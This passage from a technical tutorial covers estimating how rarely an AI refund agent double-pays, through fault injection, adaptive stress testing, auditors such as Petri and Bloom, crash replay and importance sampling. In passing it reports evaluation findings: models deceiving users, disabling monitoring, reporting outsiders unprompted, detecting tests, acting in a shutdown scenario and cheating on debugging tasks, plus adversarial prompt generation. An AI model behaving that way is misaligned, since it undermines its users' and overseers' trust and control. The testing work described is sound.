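Without reconciliation, Xu's software ends up in the third row because, by design, it doesn't resend an action whose outcome it doesn't know. If the payment service responds to a repeated request with the original result, resending the request with the same number (the fourth row) is enough to recover. The last row also depends on a clear answer from the service. If the service reports that the payment is still in progress, the shop has to wait and check again.

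Xu's full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only after saving evidence, and when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

The 100 trials reuse only 12 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 separate cases would be. Xu also collected the model's replies beforehand and fed the same ones to every version, so no model ran during the trials. This makes the comparison of the software fair but leaves out the refund agent's main difficulty. The agent's second payment comes from a new decision by the model, and the shop's code has to recognise it as a repeat of the first refund. If the code creates a new reference number for every call, the customer gets $120. If it builds the number from the order and the amount, the payment service will ignore the repeat, but it will also ignore a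 legitimate second refund when the customer returns another $60 item from the same order.

### The same error in a different place

An agent's response can depend on how the surrounding software presents an error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of error, each with a different correct response:

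- after a temporary failure, repeat the call
- after a mistake in the request, correct it and call again
- after a refusal of access, stop and tell the user

Most software reports a failed call as a message from the tool. When a temporary failure was reported this way, five of the first six models tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues then removed the failed call from the conversation and described the same error in a note attached to the user's request. With this change, the same five models responded correctly almost every time to both temporary failures and mistakes in the request.

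But this form could also keep a model from giving up when it should. Llama-3.3-70B correctly gave up after 95% of access refusals when the error came from the tool. With the failed call removed and a note not to retry, it gave up after only 2%. With the failed call left in place and the same note in a new user message, it gave up every time.

Woo and colleagues built this last form into the software that runs the model. It raised the success rate on explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of injected tool failures, by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark.

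The refund shop's test therefore has to deliver the timeout exactly as the live software would. If the live software turns a timeout into a note to the model but the test returns it as a tool message, the shop may measure a failure rate that its customers will never experience. It is safest to inject the fault before the code that formats errors, so that this code produces the message as usual.

Better recovery from temporary errors can also be dangerous. In their controlled scenarios, Woo and colleagues used read-only tools to test a note telling the model that retrying after such errors "is expected to succeed". They warn that a repeated payment may duplicate the first. If the refund shop adopted the same wording, its agent might pay twice in far more than 4% of cases where a confirmation is lost.

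### Messages between agents

Faults can also occur in the messages between agents that work together. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, with three models and three arrangements of agents. In the main experiment, they either dropped a request for work or interfered with the final handoff, in which one agent passes its evidence to the agents that check it and decide. They injected 15,882 faults, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

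Nearly all the faults spread. In 89.4% of the runs, a later step changed in some recorded way, although about a tenth of those runs still succeeded. The kind of fault made only a modest difference to the chance of failure, which ranged from 73.4% for late messages to 85.5% for incomplete ones. It made a much larger difference to whether anything signalled the problem when it happened. Zhou and colleagues had complete records for 8,335 failures:

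| Fault | Share of failures without an immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the handoff missing | 76.2% |
| Handoff corrupted but readable | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Handoff lost or past its deadline | 0% |

Overall, 20.7% of the failures were silent. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), which defines 15 types of fault for multi-agent systems, explains that the agents coordinate in free text instead of a rigid format, so a misunderstood instruction doesn't raise an error.

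The figure for incomplete messages depends on a strict definition of failure. In some tasks, the final answer counted only if it came with the expected evidence. One run was classed as a silent failure because three pieces of evidence were missing, even though the agents gave the correct answer. This rule is sensible for an agent that has to justify a refund, but many users would have called the run a success.

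Task success after a fault depended largely on whether the agents could get the lost information again. In a set of 110 website administration runs, Zhou and colleagues dropped a message containing what an agent had found on a page. In 82 runs, the agents later received another such message, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another such message failed.

One of the three arrangements of agents succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with about 3% for each of the other two. It sends a copy of the evidence to the deciding agent by a second route before the fault hits the first. This advantage therefore results from the experiment's design, and it almost vanished when the fault occurred before the copy was made. The second route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of runs with it and 17.6% of runs with a single chain of agents. Because it prevented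 many other failures, silent ones made up more than half of those that remained.

Different faults also needed different repairs. In a smaller experiment with 106 failures, resending messages and discarding duplicates repaired 67.9%, and checking the content and fetching it again repaired the other 32.1%. Neither method worked on the failures that the other repaired; resending a corrupted message, for example, delivers the same wrong information.

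### From injected faults to a failure rate

Each of these tests measures a conditional failure rate, or a loss of quality, under faults the testers chose. When a test mixes several kinds of fault, the result also depends on their proportions. Suppose an agent fails after 10% of explicit errors and 60% of wrong replies. Its failure rate would be 20% in a test with four explicit errors for every wrong reply, and 50% in a test with four wrong replies for every explicit error.

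The refund shop should therefore measure each fault separately and take the event rates from its own records. Public bug reports can suggest faults to try, but they can't supply these rates. The result still leaves out any fault that nobody thought to inject. It also depends on the agent treating an injected fault like a real one, an assumption that a later section examines.

Testing faults one at a time also doesn't show what happens when they combine. In AgentChaos, some combinations, such as a cut-off reply with a misleading status code, lowered MapCoder's success rate by up to 86 points. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With six kinds of fault and the seven boundary crossings of the recorded double payment, there are 42 ways to inject one fault, 756 ways to inject two at different crossings and 7,560 ways to inject three. Measuring a rate for each one takes many runs,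 so testers often use a program to search for the most harmful sequences.

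## Generating rare scenarios

A program can search those 7,560 combinations much faster than a person, but if it looks only for harm, it will return combinations that no customer will ever encounter. For example, the payment service might send the money, report that it rejected the payment, and repeat that false report whenever the agent checks. Any refund agent would then pay twice, so the shop would learn nothing about its own.

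Testers need scenarios that are rare but believable. They get them by searching a simulator, having a language model invent them, or rebuilding past incidents.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

In adaptive stress testing, an adversary program controls everything in a simulation that would otherwise be random. It earns a reward for making the tested system fail, and a larger one if more likely events led to the failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

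The tester provides a simulator, a definition of failure and the probability of each disturbance. A disturbance is anything that varies by chance, so an ordinary confirmation from the payment service counts as one, and so does a lost confirmation. The search returns the likeliest failing run that it could find. The adversary's total reward for a run is

**sum over all steps t of ln p(x_t | s_t), plus R_E if the run ends in a failure, or minus d if it doesn't**

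Here s_t is the situation at step t, x_t is the disturbance the adversary picks, and p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of that disturbance in that situation. R_E is a fixed reward for causing a failure, and d, the miss distance, measures how far the run was from failing. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every unlikely disturbance lowers the adversary's total reward. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable one.

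For the refund agent, suppose R_E is 50 and d is always 10. As in an earlier example, one customer in ten has already complained twice, and the agent pays again after 40% of lost confirmations with these customers and never with others. The model's own random choice is also a matter of chance, so the adversary picks that too. Two ways of causing a double payment then score as follows:

| Step | Lost confirmation | False rejection |
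|---|---|---|
| Customer | Has complained twice: ln(1/10) = −2.3 | Has not: ln(9/10) = −0.1 |
| Payment service sends the money | Never confirms it: ln(1/20,000) = −9.9 | Reports a rejection: ln(1/1,000,000,000) = −20.7 |
| Agent | Pays again: ln(4/10) = −0.9 | Pays again: ln(1) = 0 |
| Double payment | +50 | +50 |
| Total | 36.9 | 29.2 |

The lost confirmation scores 7.7 higher, so it is about 2,200 times as likely (e^7.7). Without the log-likelihood term, both runs would score 50. The search would probably settle on the false rejection, because it works with nearly every customer and always misleads the agent. Lee and colleagues point out that in many settings an adversary can almost always cause some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any driver to avoid the crash.

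The reward for failure, R_E, also has to be large enough that a failure scores higher than an ordinary run, which scores about −10.1. If R_E were zero, the double payment after a lost confirmation would score −13.1, and the adversary would learn not to disturb the agent.

The shop has never seen a false rejection, so the one-in-a-billion figure is a guess. If the shop had guessed 1 in 100,000, the false rejection would have scored 38.4 and ranked first. The method's main weakness for rare events is that its ranking depends on the probabilities of disturbances, which are least certain for disturbances missing from the records.

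### How the adversary learns

Trying every sequence of disturbances is usually impossible, so the adversary learns from its earlier attempts. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of the choices tried so far. At each situation already in the tree, the adversary picks the disturbance x with the highest value of

**Q(s, x) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, x))**

Q(s, x) is the average reward after the adversary picked disturbance x in situation s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, x) is the number of times the adversary picked x there. The second term is a bonus for disturbances the adversary has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus. When the run reaches a situation that isn't in the tree, the search adds it, finishes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages.

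The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. For two aircraft, it is the distance between them at their closest point, so a miss by 200 feet counts as a better attempt than a miss by a mile. There is no such obvious measure of how close a run came to a double payment. The shop could sample the agent's decision several times after each timeout and use the share of samples in which it pays again, but this would multiply the computation needed for every run. With a constant d, as in the table, the adversary gets no useful feedback until it first causes a double payment.

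The aircraft software did not expose its internal state, so Lee and colleagues had the adversary choose random seeds instead of disturbances. The adversary returns to an earlier situation by restarting the simulation and replaying the same seeds. This form of full replay works only if the seeds control every random process in the simulation. Language models on outside services often don't meet this requirement, as the earlier results at temperature zero suggest.

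Choosing seeds would also work poorly for the refund agent because a random seed produces each disturbance at its natural frequency. That works for aircraft, where a near-collision builds up over many small turns and climbs, and the search can improve on each of them. But a lost confirmation is a single rare draw. It would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in 2,000 simulated refunds, the number of simulations Lee and colleagues used for each two-aircraft search. The shop should let the adversary pick the fault directly and apply the 9.9-point penalty.

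### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three.

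The starting positions and the probabilities of the pilots' manoeuvres came from a statistical model fitted to radar records of American airspace. This is a generative scenario model, which can produce new encounters that resemble the recorded ones and assign a likelihood to each. The refund shop could build a simple one by counting how often each kind of customer, order and payment reply occurs in its two million records.

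The search found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three aircraft that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. Lee and colleagues also ran plain random simulation for the same computing time as the two-aircraft search, and it found no near-collisions.

These percentages are not failure rates, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to a near-collision and the adversary then used thousands of simulations to search for one. The 82 two-aircraft searches that found no failure don't prove that those starting positions were safe, because the search may have missed one.

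One of the three-aircraft failures exposed a flaw in the system. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. This run had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ under the model. Another run, in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others and may have had no safe way out, had a density of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. These values are not probabilities, because speeds and turns vary continuously, but they show that the run with the fixable flaw has a far higher relative likelihood under the model than the nearly hopeless one.

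The search also found runs in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just before passing it. The simulator left out the early alert that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues judged these runs to be even rarer than their model implied. Someone who knew the system had to spot the omission, because the score would not have revealed it.

A variant of the method compares two systems, which would suit a shop changing to a new model. The adversary runs both in parallel with the same seeds and earns its reward when the new system fails and the old one doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that its predecessor avoided, and 39 with the predecessor that ACAS X avoided. The 28 came from only 10 of the starting positions and the 39 from 22, so there were fewer separate cases than near-collisions.

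Other groups have since applied the method to different systems. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, looked for errors in the paths that flight software predicts, and found more failures, and likelier ones, than their baseline methods. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with a neural network that learns which disturbances to pick, and found likelier failures with less computation.

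### Likely words and likely events

*ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models. An adversary model learns to write prompts that use likely wording but lead another model to produce unsafe text. This avoids the gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

A language model's probabilities reflect how likely a wording is, which can differ from how likely the event is. A model would give "The payment service timed out" a fairly high probability in a conversation about refunds, but the shop's records show a timeout in only 1 of 20,000 tasks. The reward for an adversary that searches for faults in an agent's tools therefore needs event rates from records, for which a language model's probabilities are a poor substitute.

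Some searches use a different target. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also builds a tree of test cases, but it expands those whose variations have often made the model fail, with a bonus for cases it has seldom explored. It splits its effort between looking for new topics and testing cases similar to known failures. This is a sensible way to map a model's weaknesses. For the refund agent, though, a selection rule based only on failure rates would favour the false rejection, which makes the agent fail every time, over the lost confirmation, which does so 4% of the time.

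### Letting a language model write the scenario

Adaptive stress testing can only combine disturbances that somebody has programmed into the simulator. A language model can simulate a customer, a shop and a payment service from a short description, and can answer tool calls that nobody planned for. ToolEmu, an early research system of this kind from 2023, used one language model to imitate the tools of an agent that ran on another. In its adversarial mode, the first model steered towards situations where the agent was likely to do harm. Human reviewers also checked whether the failures it found were realistic, because a failure should not count against the agent if it was caused by a reply that no real tool would give.

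The tool simulator that OpenAI built for Codex works from a recorded run. An automated auditor such as Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, can start from nothing more than a paragraph of instructions, called a seed. (This has nothing to do with a random seed.) An auditor model reads the seed and invents the tested model's instructions and tools. It then plays the user, answers the tool calls, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 measures, such as deceiving the user. For the refund agent, a seed might read:

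> Play a customer who has complained twice about a $60 refund. When the agent sends the payment, return a timeout, even though the money has gone out. If the agent checks the payment, report that it went through.

The last two sentences matter most, because they stop the auditor from making up the payment's outcome, as OpenAI's tool simulator might.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial with 111 seeds and 14 models. Five auditor models each ran every seed once on every tested model, which produced 555 transcripts per tested model. Five judges scored each transcript. The transcripts included deception, attempts to disable monitoring, and cooperation with harmful requests.

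Petri's early auditors often asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal or pressed the model until it gave in. They also invented tools with vague names such as "process_financial_data" and didn't indicate how they would work. Anthropic reduced these problems by rewriting the auditor's instructions but did not eliminate them. It also found that current models are not especially good at inventing scenarios from scratch, so Petri works best when a person supplies concrete details.

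A model may also respond to the kind of story a scenario resembles. In some of Anthropic's scenarios, an agent found evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional company and could report it to outsiders. Models sometimes tried to do so even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A scenario written as a drama can therefore produce dramatic behaviour that the same facts would not produce in routine paperwork.

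*AgentWorld* (2026) describes a more constrained use of a language model as author. The simulated world already exists, and the model only writes faults to suit the task, such as making a refund tool return a service error. The harness runs eight branching rollouts by default from each important step and estimates how much the fault lowers the agent's chance of finishing the task. This measures damage over the rest of the task instead of recording only whether an attack worked. However, if the success rate is near 50%, a comparison of eight runs with the fault and eight without it would have to show a difference of about 49 percentage points to be statistically significant.

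### Making the invented world realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it. If a message looks implausible, the auditor rewrites it. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and moving the opportunities for misbehaviour to less obvious points in the conversation.

Anthropic measured the improvement by how often the tested models recognised that they were being tested. On Claude models, the two changes together cut this rate by a median of 47.3%. The checker alone cut it by 37.2% and the revised seeds alone by 21.7%.

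The changes also made several models less likely to take drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that the likely reason was that the opportunities were now so well hidden among routine material that some models never noticed them. A model that misses an opportunity gets the same good score as one that sees it and declines, so a tester should first check that the agent reached the situation. The same applies to the refund agent if the customer's two complaints are in a long order history that it never opens.

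Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. They then had a judge model try to tell the artificial transcripts from real coding sessions, as OpenAI did with its tool simulator. Across 50 audits built around impossible debugging tasks, the judge mistook the artificial transcript for the real one in 4.6% of comparisons without this material and 32.8% with it.

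The added material helped little in a more dramatic scenario, in which an agent learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. When this scenario was compared with a varied set of real transcripts, the judge almost never mistook it for a real one. Rewriting the seed raised the rate of such mistakes to 15.0%, and adding the real material as well raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also treated real conversations as suspect if they contained harmful requests. So part of the problem is the situation itself, and a rare situation may look artificial even when every detail is right.

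The comparison also depends on which real transcripts the judge receives. Kissane and colleagues used two sets of only 25 to 30 transcripts, and 25 of them came from the first author's own coding. They found no clear change in how often the tested model cheated on the debugging tasks as the audits became more realistic.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on called Dish, which runs the tested model inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with the real instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. For the refund shop, the timeout would also reach the model in its usual form.

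Real software doesn't supply the circumstances around the agent, such as who checks its work. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that current models are poor at judging such details for AI used inside companies. It proposes generating a detailed, consistent specification of the world, called a blueprint, before the audit begins. For a refund test, a blueprint might specify the shop's size, its refund limits and how long a payment takes to appear in the account, so the auditor doesn't contradict itself halfway through.

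### What an elicitation rate measures

Petri is for finding kinds of misbehaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring one kind at a time. The tester describes the behaviour, and Bloom works in four stages:

1. One model writes a detailed account of the behaviour and how it might show itself.
2. A model writes scenarios meant to bring it out.
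3. A model plays the user and the tools in each scenario, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its limit.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination.

To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one told to. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. Gupta and colleagues had tuned the judge's instructions using that model's earlier mistakes, which probably helped it.

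These checks show that Bloom can detect a behaviour and compare models. However, an elicitation rate of 40% means that a model trying to provoke the behaviour succeeded in 40% of the scenarios another model wrote for that purpose, not that the behaviour will occur in 40% of real conversations. The rate can change if a different model writes the scenarios or plays the user. For example, one of the planted quirks was a tone that grew steadily peppier. The model instructed to show this quirk scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one with most of the models that played the user, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5.

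Petri's scores depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour, a proportion that Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Changing this proportion would change the score even if the model stayed the same, just as changing a mixture of injected faults would.

### From an incident report to a family of tests

An incident has a great advantage over an invented scenario because it happened. The tester uses a report or recording to reconstruct the situation just before things went wrong, puts the new agent into it, and then varies the details.

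*Replaying real life* (2021) describes how Waymo tested its driving software in simulations of real fatal crashes. Waymo collected information on every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, excluded crashes in conditions where its cars did not operate, and reconstructed the rest. In some simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash (the initiator), and in others a driver who had to react to someone else's mistake (the responder).

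According to 9to5Google, the software avoided a crash in all 52 simulations in the first role. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) estimate that the software would have prevented 82% of the crashes in the second role.

The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because any driver who stops at red lights will prevent a crash that began when someone ran one. The responder's role is a harder test, because someone else creates the danger. But some of those crashes may have been unavoidable, so a success rate by itself doesn't show whether the software did well. In later work on the same crashes, Waymo compared its software with a model of a human driver, leaving out cases in which another vehicle struck the car from behind. The software and the model started from the same position, so the comparison measured only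 how well each avoided a collision once the danger had appeared.

Reconstruction also rests on assumptions. Most crashes have no record of every vehicle's exact speed and position beforehand, so an investigator has to estimate them. The tester must also decide where to put the simulated car. If it drives slightly slower than the original, it may reach the junction two seconds later and avoid the danger by luck. Scanlon and colleagues developed a new method for aligning their simulated car with the reconstructed crash. The simulated version of the other driver has to follow either the reconstruction or a model, though the real driver might have reacted differently to a different car.

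All these crashes also happened to human drivers, so they can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, such as taking a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist. Another limit is that Waymo ran the study on its own software.

For the refund agent, one recorded double payment can lead to many tests. In the original, the customer had complained twice, the refund was $60, and the first payment had gone through. The shop could vary:

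- the number of complaints, from none to three
- the amount, from $5 to $500
- whether the first payment went through
- whether the customer has a second, legitimate $60 refund due on the same order
- whether the order lookup also times out

Changing one detail of a scenario at a time can reveal the cause of a failure. If the shop ran 25 tests each with zero, one and two complaints, the agent would issue a second refund in about 10 of the two-complaint tests and in none of the others. Testing with a $40 refund would also expose the earlier faulty guard, which blocked second refunds only above $50.

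Language models can do much of the work of generating scenarios. Anthropic recommends drawing ideas for Petri's seeds from real incidents, and found that models are good at turning one seed into a set of similar ones. Bloom also creates variations, and its diversity setting controls what share of the scenarios are original. At 0.2, a set of 50 contains 10 original scenarios and four altered versions of each.

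Counting the altered versions as separate evidence can overstate how much evidence there is. If all five members of a family always gave the same result, 50 tests from 10 families would provide only as much evidence as 10 tests. Gupta and colleagues found that some families nearly always brought out the behaviour and others almost never did. Results varied widely for the families in between, so repeated runs are most useful there.

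### Which scenarios can have a probability

The three methods differ most in what the shop can conclude about frequency:

| | Search | Language model as author | Past incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester supplies | A simulator and the probability of each disturbance | A description of the behaviour or situation | A report or recording |
| What it can cover | Combinations of the listed disturbances | Almost anything that someone can describe | What has happened, and close variants |
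| What makes it plausible | The accuracy of the probabilities | The author's knowledge of the real setting | The original event, but not the variants |
| Probability of the scenario | Yes, if the supplied probabilities are right | None | The original's can come from records, the variants' usually can't |

A search can calculate a failure's probability because the tester supplied a probability for every step. In the refund example, the winning run has a probability of 1/10 × 1/20,000 × 4/10, or 2 in a million, which is the agent's entire rate of double payments. Usually a system can fail in many ways, and the most likely one accounts for only part of the total failure rate. The search also treats small and large failures alike. Once Lee and colleagues' adversary has found a failure, it only tries to make that failure more likely, so it may miss a slightly rarer but far more harmful one.

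A collection of incidents can also show how often each kind occurs, if it is complete. Waymo used every fatal crash in one area over ten years, so common kinds of crash count for more in its 82% result than unusual ones. The ten most memorable crashes might have made a harder test, but they would have shown little about typical fatal crashes.

The methods also work well together. A language model could list faults that the shop's engineers hadn't considered, the engineers could strike out the impossible ones, and a search could then combine the rest using event rates from the shop's records. The records have no rate for the new kind of error that the payment service will introduce next month. The shop can already test how its agent responds to that error, but it will have to ask the payment company how often the error will occur, or guess.

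## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

A search can find the likeliest way for the refund agent to pay twice, but the shop also needs to know how many double payments to expect in all. The simplest estimate comes from plain sampling, in which the tester runs the agent n times on ordinary tasks and divides the number of failures by n. If the true failure rate is p, the test should produce about np failures, give or take √(np). As a share of the estimate, the typical error is therefore

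**relative error ≈ √(np)/(np) = 1/√(np)**

The relative error of the estimate depends only on the number of failures observed. A test with 100 failures has a relative error of about 10%, whether it took a hundred thousand runs or a billion. That 10% is one standard error, and the 95% range is about twice as wide, which is why the earlier examples needed 96 failures to get within 20%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that it takes about 100 billion runs to estimate a one-in-a-billion failure probability with a relative error of 10%.

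### Forcing the timeout and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the test and then corrects for it. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the run is a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

**p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)**

The right-hand side is an average over test runs, so the tester can estimate it by adding up the weights w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) of the failed runs and dividing by n. Off-policy evaluation applies the same kind of weight to old records, but here the tester chooses Q in advance and can pick one that produces many failures.

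For the refund agent, the calculation has four steps:

1. The shop puts a lost confirmation into a random half of 2,000 test runs and leaves everything else as it is in real use.
2. The agent pays twice in 4% of the 1,000 runs with a timeout, which makes 40 double payments.
3. A timeout has a probability of 1/20,000 in real use and 1/2 in the test, so each double payment gets a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/2) = 0.0001.
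4. The estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.0001/2,000, or 2 per million.

The weight has only one factor because everything else in the run, including the agent's behaviour, is equally likely in the test and in real use, so it cancels out. With 40 double payments, the relative error is about 16%. Plain sampling would need 20 million runs to produce 40 double payments, 10,000 times as many runs as the test used.

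The calculation assumes an event rate of 1 in 20,000. If confirmations actually go missing twice as often, the true failure rate is also twice as high, and the test cannot detect the difference.

The 1,000 runs without a timeout contribute little. Each has a weight of about 2, so a single double payment among them would add 1,000 per million to the estimate, 500 times as much as all the double payments after a timeout combined. If none of them fails, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 0.3%. The estimate of 2 per million therefore covers only double payments after a timeout. A shop that wants only that figure should force the timeout in all 2,000 runs, which would give 80 double payments and a relative error of 11%.

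It could go further and oversample the customers who make the agent fail. In the earlier example, these were the 10% who had already complained twice, and the agent paid again after 40% of their timeouts. The table shows what happens if the shop forces a timeout in all 2,000 runs and also changes the share of these customers:

| Share of runs with a customer who has complained twice | Double payments to expect | Weight of each | Estimate |
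|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 0.00001 | 2 per million, with a relative error of 4% |
| 10%, as in real use | 80 | 0.00005 | 2 per million, with a relative error of 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.05 | Usually 0, otherwise at least 25 per million |

All three designs are unbiased, meaning that their estimates average 2 per million over many repetitions of the test. But the last design gives an estimate of zero in 92% of those repetitions.

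### When the rare part is the agent's own choice

The harness supplies the payment service's replies, so it can force a timeout. It has to leave the decision to pay again to the agent, because the shop wants to measure that decision. Suppose a new version of the agent pays again after 1 in 10,000 timeouts. Even with a timeout in every run, the shop would need about 400,000 runs to see 40 double payments.

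Angell and colleagues deal with this by drawing the replies from a second model that is more prone to the failure. They then weight each reply by how likely the tested model was to write it:

**estimate = (1/k) × sum over k replies of h(x) × p_target(x | c)/q(x | c)**

Here c is the request and x is a reply. The judge's verdict, h(x), is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The tested model would write x with probability p_target, and the second model would write it with probability q. Each of these two probabilities is the product of the probabilities of the individual words in x.

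For example, the second model might pay again after half of all timeouts. In 200 samples it would pay again about 100 times, and each repeat payment would get a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002/200, which matches the tested model's rate of 1 in 10,000. The weights are all equal only if the two models word their repeat payments in the same proportions.

For each harmful request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted replies with one from 10,000 ordinary replies by the tested model. The two estimates agreed for most requests. They report matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and measuring probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. They also tried the method on innocent but leading questions, to measure how often two models flattered the user or made things up. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary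 sampling at every sample size, with the largest gains for the rarer behaviour.

Brute force provides only a rough check at these rates, since ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful replies, so it can't check estimates much below 1 in 10,000. The method still produces such estimates. For one request to the model Phi-4, it gave a probability of 5 in a trillion, which it seems safest to read as "very small".

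The method requires that the second model be able to write anything the tested model might write. Suppose the refund agent sometimes pays twice by using a batch payment tool, and the second model never uses that tool. Then the estimate will leave out this failure however many samples the tester draws. Angell and colleagues prevent this by blending the two models, so that each word has some chance of coming from the tested model's own probabilities. If the tested model's share of the blend is 10%, the weight of any single word can't exceed 10. The weight of a 50-word reply could still be enormous, so although blending guarantees that the estimate will eventually be right, it may take a very large number of samples.

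The tester also needs the probability that each model assigns to an exact piece of text. Angell and colleagues could get these probabilities because they worked with open models, but testers who use a model through an online service often can't.

### Failures that the weights don't reveal

A second model that fails often isn't enough. It also has to fail in the same ways as the tested model, and in similar proportions. Yang and colleagues separate the two requirements in a formula for the squared relative error of an estimate from N samples:

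**(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]**

The first term depends on r, the rate at which the second model fails. In the second term, D measures how unevenly that model reproduces the different ways of failing, and D is zero if the model keeps their proportions. The same formula applies to forced events. In the test with timeouts in half of 2,000 runs, r is 0.02 and D is 0, so the squared relative error is 49/2,000 and the relative error is 16%, as before.

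Now suppose the refund agent pays twice for two reasons, equally often: it gives in to an angry customer, or it misreads the error message. The second model fails in half of its samples, but 99% of its failures involve angry customers. D is then about 24, and 1,000 samples give a relative error of 22% instead of 3%. With 100 samples, there is a 61% chance that no failure from a misread error message appears. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, but the failures in the sample will all have similar weights, so the tester will have no warning. Yang and colleagues caution that the observed weights can't show that the sample covers unobserved paths.

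Their own method, Iterative Unalignment, builds the second model by adjusting a copy of the tested one over many rounds. Each round balances making the event more common against staying close to the original, with more emphasis on closeness when the weights become too uneven. It needs no examples of the failure to start with, which helps because finding them is often the hard part.

Yang and colleagues tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using two small models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word) in a text of up to 50 tokens. They chose such events because the true probability is easy to calculate. They added up the model's probability of writing the token next at each point where it hadn't yet appeared, instead of waiting for it to appear. One ordinary run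 therefore provides evidence about every token in the vocabulary.

For word events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the work of adjusting the copy. Individual estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for a typical event rarer than one in ten million. That may be precise enough for a developer who needs to know whether a failure will happen daily or once a century.

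The refund shop could use the method that Yang and colleagues used to find the true probabilities. If the shop can see its model's word probabilities, and the first word of an action shows whether the agent is paying or checking, the shop can get the chance of a second payment after each timeout from one reading instead of hundreds of repeated runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Some failures build up in stages, and multilevel splitting estimates one stage at a time. The tester chooses a score that measures how close a run has come to failing, and a series of levels on that score. With three levels, the last of which is the failure itself, the probability is

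**P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(level 3 | level 2)**

Each factor is much larger than the product, so each needs far fewer runs to measure.

Suppose the payment service has an outage in which it sends money but never confirms it. The shop wants to know how often its agent would send the same refund four times. The score is the number of payments, and the tester proceeds as follows:

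1. Run the agent 1,000 times in a simulated outage. In 40 runs, it makes a second payment. Save the state of each of these runs at that moment.
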